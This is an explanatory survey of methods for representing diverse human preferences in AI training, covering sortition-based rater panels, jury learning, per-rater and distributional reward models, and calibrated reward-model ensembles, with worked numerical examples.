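Like raking, quotas on single attributes can leave people with certain combinations of attributes underrepresented. In an experiment in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), a selection method then in use met its quotas but gave too low a chance of selection to people who belonged to several groups that rarely volunteer. Some members of the population had less than half the chance they would have had in an equal lottery.

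### Democratic Preference Optimization

Sana and colleagues applied sortition to the PRISM ratings in a method called Democratic Preference Optimization. They set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its target, so a 20% target allowed 18 to 22%. They set no quotas for the answers "Other" or "Prefer not to say". The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 raters.

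The "hard panel" version uses LEXIMIN to draw one panel and trains only on its members' 5,737 pairs. The "soft panel" version keeps all 57,750 pairs but weights each rater by their chance of selection. Both versions also divide each rater's total loss by their number of comparisons.

To see how the two versions are related, let $L_i$ be rater $i$'s average loss, $\pi_i$ their chance of selection and $k$ the panel size. The loss for a hard panel $S$ is the average of its members' losses. Across all the panels that the lottery could draw, $L_i$ is included with probability $\pi_i$, so the expected loss is

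$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i L_i$$

Every panel has exactly $k$ members, so the selection chances add up to $k$. The right side is therefore the weighted average that the soft panel uses. This holds for any given model, but training on one panel may not produce the same model as training on the weighted pool.

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They tested the models on the 75 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*, with 40 questions per principle. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The hard-panel model beat the full-pool model in 61.8% of comparisons, and the soft-panel model beat it in 52.0%.

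| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Average uses of each pair | Average number of rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

Sana and colleagues conclude that demographic representativeness moves models towards the public's values. But the soft panel has the same demographic targets as the hard panel and a far smaller advantage, so something other than demographics probably explains much of the 61.8%.

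Repetition may explain why the models with fewer pairs scored higher. Every trained model received the same number of updates, so these models saw each pair more often. When Sana and colleagues retrained the two models with the smallest datasets for fewer steps, the order stayed the same, but the hard panel's pairs were still used about 12 times each. A model trained on 145 raters drawn at random without quotas would be a better control, but none of the five models was trained this way.

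The result may also be due to chance, since the lottery drew only one panel and another might have produced a weaker model. The 95% interval for the hard panel's win rate, 60.2 to 63.4%, reflects only variation in the rankings, not variation between panels. The models came in the same order at 1 and 3 billion parameters, which makes a fluke of one training run less likely but doesn't show whether another panel would give the same result.

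Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the US, and 27 were in the UK. A retired British Protestant could also help fill the quotas for age, religion and employment without sharing American views on guns or healthcare. Sana and colleagues describe including people outside the US as a practical compromise to enlarge the pool.

The automated judge adds further uncertainty. Its five rankings of each set of answers mostly agreed, which shows that it was consistent but not that it agreed with the public. It also preferred the longer answer in 53.7% of comparisons, a slightly larger advantage than the soft panel's 52.0%. The 75 principles had already passed a test of broad agreement across opinion groups, so they leave out many of the disputes where the choice of weights would matter most. Asking a new sample of Americans to compare the models' answers to contested questions would be a more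 direct test.

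## Can a panel be composed after the ratings are collected?

The 145 people whom Sana and colleagues chose by lottery could influence training only through responses they had already rated. To get their verdict on a new response, a developer would have to ask them again. The developer could instead model each rater separately. If a model can predict how every rater in a dataset would judge any response, the developer can choose afterwards whose predicted judgments count, and change that choice without collecting new ratings.

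*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea for toxic comments on social media. The dataset had 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters also stated their gender, race, political affiliation and other attributes. If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time, so giving each comment a single label would overrule many of them.

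### From predicted ratings to a verdict

The model takes a vector for the text, a vector for the individual rater and vectors for the rater's groups. It combines these into one predicted rating using a network borrowed from recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like a film. The group vectors help when a rater has given few ratings, because the model can learn from other members of the same groups. The individual vector captures how the rater differs from those members.

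The developer then describes a jury, for example six women and six men. The software randomly draws raters who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages, so that a few unusual juries don't decide the result.

Here is an invented example with eight participants and juries of three. The model predicts, on a scale from 0 to 4, how one-sided each participant would find response Y, which argues for one side of the basic income debate. A jury rejects the response if the average of its members' predicted ratings is at least 2. The predictions are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 for group A, and 2.5, 3, 3 and 3.5 for group B. Each composition below allows 24 different juries.

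| Jury | Median of the jury averages | Juries that reject Y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from A, one from B | 1.83 | 9 of 24 | Accept |
| One from A, two from B | 2.42 | 24 of 24 | Reject |

Moving one seat from A to B reverses the verdict, although no prediction has changed. The first verdict is also fragile, since more than a third of the juries with the original composition would have rejected the response. Gordon and colleagues' software reports this share and can also search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict, which they call a counterfactual jury.

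They measured how far predictions were from real ratings of comments that the model had not seen:

| Model | Average error on the 0–4 scale |
|---|---|
| Text only, trained on combined ratings | 0.90 |
| Text and groups | 0.81 |
| Text, groups and individual raters | 0.61 |

The full model's error also differed less between groups. The text-only model's error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the full model's was 0.65 and 0.62.

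To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose them. The 16 juries the researchers analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as juries matching the dataset's mix of raters would have. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, and these comments were more divisive than the rest. The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of composition, because it compares two different models, which would disagree about some comments even if the juries had matched the dataset. Comparing the moderators' juries with dataset-matched juries in the same model would have isolated the effect of the moderators' choices.

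### Three ways to model a rater

The simplest design gives each rater a separate output. A shared language model processes the text, and each rater has a final layer trained only on their own labels. This works well if everyone has rated hundreds of items, but Zhang and Çöltekin argue that the 20 or so ratings per person in many crowdsourced datasets are too few to train a separate layer.

Jury learning represents each rater with a vector and uses one shared network to interpret all the vectors, so it needs less data per person. Raters who judge alike end up with similar vectors, so each one's ratings help the model predict the others'. But Gordon and colleagues warn that the model may treat unusual people as more typical than they are and so erase their views.

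The third design builds each person's reward model as a mixture of a few shared components. For person $n$ and response $y$, the score is

$$R_n(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\, v_k(y)$$

where $v_k(y)$ is the score that component $k$ gives the response and $w_{nk}$ is how much the person cares about that component. Suppose there are two components, even-handedness and directness. Response X scores 2 and 0 on them, and response Y scores 0 and 2. Someone with weights of 1 and 0.4 gives X a score of 2 and Y a score of 0.8, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 77% chance that they prefer X. For someone with the weights reversed, the chance is 23%. Components learned from real data usually don't have such clear meanings.

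Adding a person requires only $K$ new numbers, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate them. However, the model can't represent preferences outside its components, so if an outlook was missing from the original responses, the model can't capture it in new participants either.

### Replacing the jury as opinions change

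Freedman uses these mixtures in a three-stage pipeline. The first stage learns the components and everyone's weights from preference labels. In the second, a language model writes several candidate responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the response that the user sees. In the third, which keeps the jury up to date, new participants answer a small set of comparisons, and the developer estimates their weights without changing the components.

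To test this, Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The components were six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights by hand so that most of the simulated people from the 16th century valued authority and purity, while most from the 21st valued care and equality. The estimated reward models ordered 86 to 91% of response pairs the same way as the simulated people's true preferences.

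Juries of 30 then chose responses to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases. For juries mixed across centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On gender equality, the two rules that rely on first choices usually picked the 16th-century jury's favourite, while the two that use whole rankings usually picked the 20th-century jury's. A diverse jury's decision can therefore depend on the voting rule the developer chooses, as well as on who the jurors are.

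The 86 to 91% figure is probably optimistic for real people, because the simulated jurors' preferences were exact mixtures of the six components and the software was given those components instead of having to learn them. Freedman acknowledges that the experiment only illustrates the pipeline.

Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury can drift from the public. Suppose the developer recruits new jurors in regular rounds and keeps those from the last $\omega$ rounds. If public values move by at most $\delta$ per round, then

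$$\text{distance from the public} \le \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Keeping five rounds adds an error of up to $2\delta$ because some jurors' answers are old. Keeping only the latest round removes this error but leaves a fifth as many jurors, which increases the sampling error.

### How little demographics reveal about a person

Developers usually describe juries by demographics, and the main objection is that demographics predict individual judgments poorly. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 5,002 raters from the dataset that Gordon and colleagues used. They started with a separate output for each rater and added a layer shared by each demographic group. As a control, they shuffled people between groups. These are some of their F1 scores, out of 100:

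| Raters | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Ages 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Gordon and colleagues' results don't contradict this. Their group-only model beat the text-only one, but the text-only model was trained on combined ratings, so some of its disadvantage may be unrelated to demographics.

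Zhang and Çöltekin found that combinations of attributes do better than single ones, but in *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), even combinations barely helped predict the ratings of people who weren't in the training data. The study tested combinations of age, gender, race and education on five datasets with 147,297 ratings. It compared a language model trained on the text alone with models also given the rater's attributes, an ID number, or both. For raters who were in the training data, attributes improved predictions, but the ID number improved them much more, and adding attributes to the ID gained almost nothing.

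The improvement for familiar raters came mostly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data. In one dataset, for example, only one rater fitted the profile "Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education", so the profile worked like an ID number. There was no consistent gain for profiles that many raters shared. This supports the suspicion that Zhang and Çöltekin's model partly learned to recognise individuals.

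The objection is most damaging to jurors simulated from a profile alone. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) told 23 open models to judge texts as a member of a given group, then compared the answers with that group's real ratings, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. For models trained to follow instructions, the profile "Black" lowered similarity to Black raters' judgments of offensiveness by 0.074. Women's offensiveness ratings were only 0.003 above the average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile "woman" raised these models' ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have applied a stereotype that women take more offence.

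Jury learning is less exposed to this problem because each juror is a real person whose ratings inform the prediction. But if women and men barely differ in their judgments, reserving six seats for women will barely change the verdict. A developer who wants both sides of a dispute on the jury would do better to choose jurors by their past votes or ratings.

### When attributes help

A jury's verdict is an average of its members' ratings, and jurors' attributes may be more useful for predicting averages than individual ratings. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a judgment as the sum of a baseline for the text, a shift for the rater's demographics, and a personal remainder. If the remainders are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, their average over $n$ people has variance $\sigma^2/n$. With 12 jurors, the standard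 deviation of the average remainder is 29% of that for one person, while averaging leaves any shift the jurors share unchanged.

In their three datasets, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than people from different groups. For models that received instructions but no extra training, the accuracy figures were as follows:

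| Prediction | Text only | With attributes and reasoning about them |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Groups | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| All raters together | 67.3% | 69.0% |

This is modest support for using attributes, and weaker support for using them to compose a jury. Part of the gain came from correcting a general tendency to overestimate agreement. Without attributes, the models predicted near-unanimous agreement that a text was inoffensive for 37.1% of texts, when the true figure was 16.8%. Adding information about a particular rater made the models predict more disagreement, which improves the estimate for everyone without capturing how groups differ. For a jury's composition to matter in the right cases, the models must also identify which texts a group would find unusually offensive or inoffensive. When Wang and colleagues tested this, the best result was less than 4 percentage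 points above chance.

### Which raters the models get wrong

Models that ignore demographics and learn from each person's ratings are instead less accurate for raters who disagree more with others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets and found that each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by 0.025 of its largest possible value. On a scale from 0 to 4, where the largest squared error is 16, that is an increase of 0.4.

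Some of this error is unavoidable, because careless raters also disagree with others, and their random answers can't be predicted. But the result should worry anyone who uses simulated juries to protect minority views, since dissenters' ratings are predicted least reliably. Similar average errors across racial groups, as in jury learning, don't rule out this problem, because every group includes dissenters.

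Prediction errors were not significantly larger for people who had given fewer ratings. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people could therefore withhold data without getting much worse predictions, but they didn't test this by removing anyone's ratings. People who rate little may differ in other ways from those who rate a lot.

### Does a simulated juror represent anyone?

The best argument for simulated juries is that the usual alternative also favours some people's judgments but hides the choice. A classifier trained on majority labels in effect has a jury of whoever labelled the data. In Gordon and colleagues' dataset, that jury was 74% white. Stating a simulated jury's composition at least gives critics something specific to object to.

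Even an accurate prediction, though, only estimates what someone would say. Real jurors can hear evidence, argue and change their minds, and Gordon and colleagues accept that their simulated jurors do none of this. Being paid to rate comments also doesn't amount to agreeing that a model can judge other questions on your behalf. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that demographic prompting shouldn't replace recruiting real raters from the groups concerned. The same caution applies to jury learning when a developer wants to claim that a group approves of something. The case for simulation is stronger when people still make the final decision. For example, Gordon and colleagues imagine a platform using jury predictions to decide which comments human moderators should see first.

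In the original design, the developer sets the jury's composition and could leave out an affected group or, as Gordon and colleagues point out, choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier. A company could also blame the jury for an unpopular decision caused by its own choice of jurors. In US courts, by contrast, the opposing sides argue over who sits on the jury. Gordon and colleagues therefore want companies to publish their jury compositions and let the people affected challenge them. They also propose a public version of the software so anyone can see what a different jury would have decided.

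Composing the jury after the ratings are collected also lets a developer try different compositions until one gives the verdict they want, and the search for counterfactual juries makes this easy. Publishing the final composition wouldn't reveal the discarded ones, so a better safeguard is to fix the composition, or a rule for varying it by subject, before anyone sees the verdicts.

A developer could also show each participant a sample of the judgments the model predicts for them, and let them correct errors or withdraw. The corrections would be new ratings, and they would be most valuable from the dissenters whose judgments the models predict worst. Participants should review their predictions privately, as Gordon and colleagues warn that attributes such as sexual orientation could leak from a jury system.

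## What happens to disagreement inside a reward model?

Jury learning requires a record of which rater gave which label. When labels are anonymous, developers usually pool them and train a reward model that gives each response a single score. As the 60/40 example showed, the gap between two scores can reflect how evenly the choices split, but not whether people are divided or nearly indifferent.

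Researchers have proposed reward models that retain more information about disagreement. A model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response can keep some information about how much judgments of that response vary. A set of reward models that vote can keep the share of people who prefer each response in a pair. If the labels are anonymous, no reward model can record who disagreed with whom. The most direct evidence that predicted distributions follow human disagreement comes from repeated human ratings. Some other results depend on disagreement that researchers created by mixing two sets of instructions or using models as voters.

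### Contested pairs get large gaps too

Reward models that give each response a single score can separate two responses almost as widely when raters disagree as when they agree, even though single scores would allow a smaller gap. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict combined helpfulness ratings, gave the two responses in a pair scores that differed on average by 1.57 when raters agreed, 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. Training on every rater's label made the models less decisive overall, but the gaps for contested pairs were still similar to those for agreed pairs.

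To do better, a model has to recognise from the text alone that a new pair will divide people. To find out what reward models learn instead, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same model on 25 random subsets of the data and compared its predictions for each pair when the pair was in the training data and when it wasn't. In PRISM, the best predictor of the reward models' success was which language model had written each response. The reward models had apparently learned the styles that raters usually liked. They did badly on new pairs in which a rater rejected one of these styles, but much better once they had trained on those pairs. This suggests that they memorise many dissenting choices as exceptions, without learning to predict when people will dissent again.

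### Pooled training as a voting rule

When a prompt has three or more responses, a single set of scores may not match the split in votes on every pair. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give any response any score.

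The result follows from the reward-model loss. Without a penalty on large scores, the loss reaches its minimum when every response $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{c \ne a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \ne a} p(a,c)$$

where $r_a$ is the score of $a$ and $p(a,c)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $c$. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ if it meets each rival once, and the right side is the actual number. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores must follow the order of the actual wins.

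Suppose 60 people rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X beats Y by 60 to 40 and beats Z by the same margin, while everyone prefers Y to Z. The totals are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for X, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for Y and 0.4 for Z. The model therefore gives Y the highest score, although most people prefer X to Y. Solving the equations gives these probabilities:

| Pair | People who prefer the first | Fitted probability |
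|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 60% | 42% |
| X and Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y and Z | 100% | 82% |

The fitted gap is 0.31 in favour of Y. Without Z, it would be 0.405 in favour of X.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. Y is still a reasonable winner, because nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank X last. The more serious problem is that the order of X and Y depends on Z, which nobody ranks first, and on how often people see Z. If each comparison with Z is half as common as the comparison between X and Y, X and Y tie. If it is rarer than that, X wins. As with range normalization, whoever picks the responses and pairs can therefore change the result.

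Participants can also change the result by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives them a reason to do so. If all 60 supporters of X pretend to rank Y last, the totals become 1.2 for X, 1.0 for Z and 0.8 for Y.

Borda count can also rank responses differently from average utility even when every majority favours the response with the higher average. In another of their examples, response A gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and everyone else 0, B gives 90% of people 3 and the rest 1, and C gives everyone 2. A has the highest average, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and beats both by 60 to 40. But B beats C by 90 to 10, so Borda count ranks B first, with a total of 1.3 (0.4 against A plus 0.9 against C) to A's 1.2 (0.6 against each).

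The scores are certain to follow average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This condition is plausible when the deviations are ordinary mistakes, but not on political questions, where some responses divide people far more than others.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response. Their simpler version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability of preferring one response to another is

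$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

A response's pattern of wins gives some information about its standard deviation, even though no label contains one. Suppose an ordinary response and a divisive one both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Against a better response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary response should win 8% of the time and the divisive one 26%. Against a worse response with a mean of -2 and a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary response should win 92% of the time and the divisive one 74%. A response therefore gets a large standard deviation if it beats better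 responses and loses to worse ones unusually often. A response that people find hard to judge would produce the same pattern, so the standard deviation reflects noise as well as real disagreement.

To test the method, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some labels say which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. The prompts gave away which instruction the raters had followed, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then measured

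$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu)}{\text{Var}(\mu) + \text{average of } s^2}$$

which is 1 when the responses' means account for all the variation in scores. The simpler version had an $r^2$ of 0.89 when trained on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on both together. The method had detected the conflict without knowing which instruction produced which label.

The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. On 187 pairs of safe and harmful responses, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. Using the 1st percentile of the ten-score distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A low percentile penalises responses that are excellent by one standard and terrible by another. The experiment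 is weak evidence about how the method handles people with different values, because the conflict was between two instructions and a language model generated half of the labels.

### Fixing the scale with anchors

Comparisons don't determine the absolute size of the standard deviations. A 60/40 split requires the fraction inside $\Phi$ to be 0.253, which fits a mean gap of 0.253 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or a gap of 2.53 with a combined standard deviation of 10. Collecting more pairs doesn't help because, as Fang and colleagues show, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. We can therefore use comparisons to estimate that one response divides people three times as much as another, but not to tell whether either divides them a lot.

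Their solution is the pair of extra labels mentioned earlier, which record whether a response passes a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of passing, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

For example, with the bars at -1 and 1, a response that has an 84% chance of passing the low bar and a 16% chance of passing the high one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is 2.

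Fang and colleagues trained reward models on soft labels from three datasets with human raters, and on PersonalLLM, where the ten "voters" are reward models. The anchors came from Skywork (an existing reward model) and two DeepSeek language models. The table gives accuracy for versions based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. RewardBench and PPE-P are standard tests of reward models, and PPE-P uses human preferences.

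| Reward model | MultiPref training: RewardBench | MultiPref training: PPE-P | HelpSteer2 training: RewardBench | HelpSteer2 training: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 59.9% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
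| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

Anchors clearly helped on RewardBench after training on MultiPref, but made little difference elsewhere in the table. Some of the gain may come from copying a stronger model, since Skywork scored 93.1% on RewardBench. Copying can't be the full explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 81.7%, less than the reward model that used its anchors. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary reward model trained with the same extra labels.

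These accuracy figures don't show whether the standard deviations match human disagreement. Fang and colleagues used only a simulation to check that the method recovers the right values. With real data, each judge gave a response one score, so the anchors contain no information about differences between people. The researchers also discarded pairs with tied votes, which are among the most contested. A consultation could get better anchors by asking several participants whether each response is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

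### Comparing predicted spreads with human ratings

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested predicted distributions against people's ratings. Their reward model starts with random noise and, guided by the prompt and response, refines it step by step into a score. Their standard setup repeats this 32 times to produce a distribution of scores, which can have any shape, including several peaks. The version they compared with human ratings was trained on ratings rather than comparisons, so its scale wasn't arbitrary.

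The test used HelpSteer2 responses that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For 43% of responses, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart, and 24% got both low and high ratings. The model's predicted distributions were a distance of 0.80 from the human ones, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that used the dataset's overall distribution for every response. For correctness ratings, the model beat the baseline on the same measure but did slightly worse on two others.

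The model's predictions had several peaks for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. This is evidence from human ratings that the model detects some disagreement, but the signal is weak. If these rates apply to the whole set, seeing several peaks raises the chance that raters differed by at least two points from 43% to only about 53%. Zhang and colleagues also found that modelling distributions improved the identification of contested pairs by 0.16, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

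HelpSteer2 has only a few ratings per response, so one careless rating can create a second peak in the distribution. Neither study collected repeat ratings from the same people, so neither can show how much of the variation would last.

### Several reward models that vote

A weighted set of reward models can reproduce the public's splits between X, Y and Z exactly. For example, one model with a weight of 0.6 could rank them X, Y, Z, and another with a weight of 0.4 could rank them Y, Z, X. If each model's weight counts toward the response it scores higher, the splits are 60/40 for X over Y, 60/40 for X over Z and 100/0 for Y over Z, the same as the public's. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call such a set pairwise calibrated in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They measure its error as the average squared difference between the total weight behind a response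 and the share of people who prefer it.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models can come close to perfect calibration. The number of models needed is at most proportional to one over the permitted error, so halving the error about doubles this limit. No efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt with known public shares, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The researchers therefore add one model at a time. They train the first on the soft labels and each later one on the remaining error, recalculating the weights after each addition.

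They trained sets of eight models on PersonalLLM and three datasets with human raters: MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a collection of Reddit summaries. The human datasets averaged 3.5 to 7.6 raters per pair. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error a single model could achieve by voting for one response in each pair. For a 60/40 split, that error is 0.4² = 0.16.

This baseline is easy to beat. A Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 0.405 predicts 60% and has no error on the pair, but the baseline counts its prediction as 100% for X. Halpern and colleagues look only at the order because, they argue, it largely determines what a policy learns. The comparison is useful for that purpose, but it doesn't show that the set predicts public splits better than an ordinary reward model trained on soft labels. The measured error also includes noise from having few raters. If the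 true split is 60/40 and four people vote, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06.

Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the models in each set were near-copies of each other by having them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, though less among the models trained on Reddit summaries. These differences may not reflect different outlooks, since models that learned from leftover noise would also produce different rankings.

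They also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward models without losing too much calibration. They measure extremeness by how often a model disagrees with the public, which could count against a small minority. Suppose 10% of people rank the responses Y, Z, X and the other 90% rank them X, Y, Z. A reward model that perfectly represents the 10% disagrees with a random person on 60% of pairs, compared with 7% for a model that represents the majority. A rule that removes any model with more than three times the lowest possible disagreement would delete the minority's model.

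### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

The reward models in a calibrated set don't necessarily correspond to real groups. Suppose 100 people split 60/40 on each of two prompts, but each person answers only one of them. The same 40 people might be in the minority on both prompts. If the two opinions are unrelated, only 16 people would be in both minorities. If the minorities don't overlap, 80 people would be in the minority exactly once. All three cases produce the same data, so no training method can use it to determine whether the same people are in the minority each time.

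The same problem occurs with a single prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two populations ranking three responses, renamed X, Y and Z here. In the first, half of the people rank Y, X, Z and half rank Z, X, Y. In the second, half rank X, Y, Z and half rank Z, Y, X. People split 50/50 on every pair in both populations, but X is everyone's second choice in the first population, whereas in the second, half of the people rank it first and half rank it last.

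Linking two answers from the same person is enough to tell these populations apart. If everyone compares X with Y and then X with Z, X wins exactly one comparison per person in the first population. In the second, X wins both comparisons for half of the people and neither for the rest. Linking the answers requires only a random ID for each participant, not demographic data.

Asking someone about the same pair again serves a different purpose: as explained earlier, it separates lasting preferences from passing ones. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single anonymous choices can't do this, and that they can't reveal how many people had no preference but were forced to choose. These three populations would all produce a 60/40 split:

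| Population | Would change their answer if asked again | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 firmly prefer X, 40 firmly prefer Y | 0% | 0% |
| 100 people each choose X six times in ten | 48% | 0% |
| 20 firmly prefer X, 80 have no preference and pick at random | 40% | 80% |

Repeated answers identify lasting disagreement, and an option to abstain identifies the share with no preference. A developer needs both to learn both quantities.

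Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and they too have to assume that people don't repeat a remembered answer. The theorem requires about 61,000 single answers and 15,000 repeated ones to guarantee 95% confidence in classifying one pair correctly when each quantity is 0.1 from its cut-off. This is a worst-case bound, and their simulations used 512 single answers per pair and at most 64 repeats. They suggest collecting repeats for only a small part of a dataset.

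Even linked answers have limits. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that researchers don't fully understand when data can identify a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each hidden group. With many comparisons per person, a developer can estimate each person's scores and look for groups afterwards. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses this kind of data, but must set the average of each person's scores to zero because comparisons don't determine it.

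## Can a reward model be trained to predict approval across groups?

A developer can't decide which response to prefer from a record of disagreement alone. One option is to favour responses that people who usually disagree with each other both approve of. To do this, a reward model predicts how each of several people would judge a response, and a formula combines the predictions into one score. Researchers have used such reward models to pick the best of several texts that a language model had written. Training the language model itself on the combined score is a newer idea, and there is little public evidence on how well it works.

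### Predicting each person's agreement

The basic design comes from Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, mostly in groups of four or five, to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model used each group's opinions to draft statements the group might agree on. Each participant then rated the drafts from 1 to 7, once for agreement and once for quality.

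To train the reward model, the researchers turned each person's six agreement ratings into up to 15 pairs, leaving out ties and people whose repeat ratings were inconsistent. The model takes a question, one person's written opinion and a draft, and scores how much that person would agree with the draft. Because the written opinion is the only information about the person that the model uses, it can make predictions for someone who has never rated anything.

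A welfare function then combines the scores $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of the group's members:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the ordinary average. A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the least satisfied people, and as $\alpha$ approaches infinity, only the lowest score counts. Suppose draft A gets predicted scores of 2 and 6 from two people, and draft B gets 3.5 from both. Draft A scores higher at $\alpha = 0$ (4 to 3.5), but draft B scores higher at $\alpha = 2$ (3.5 to 3).

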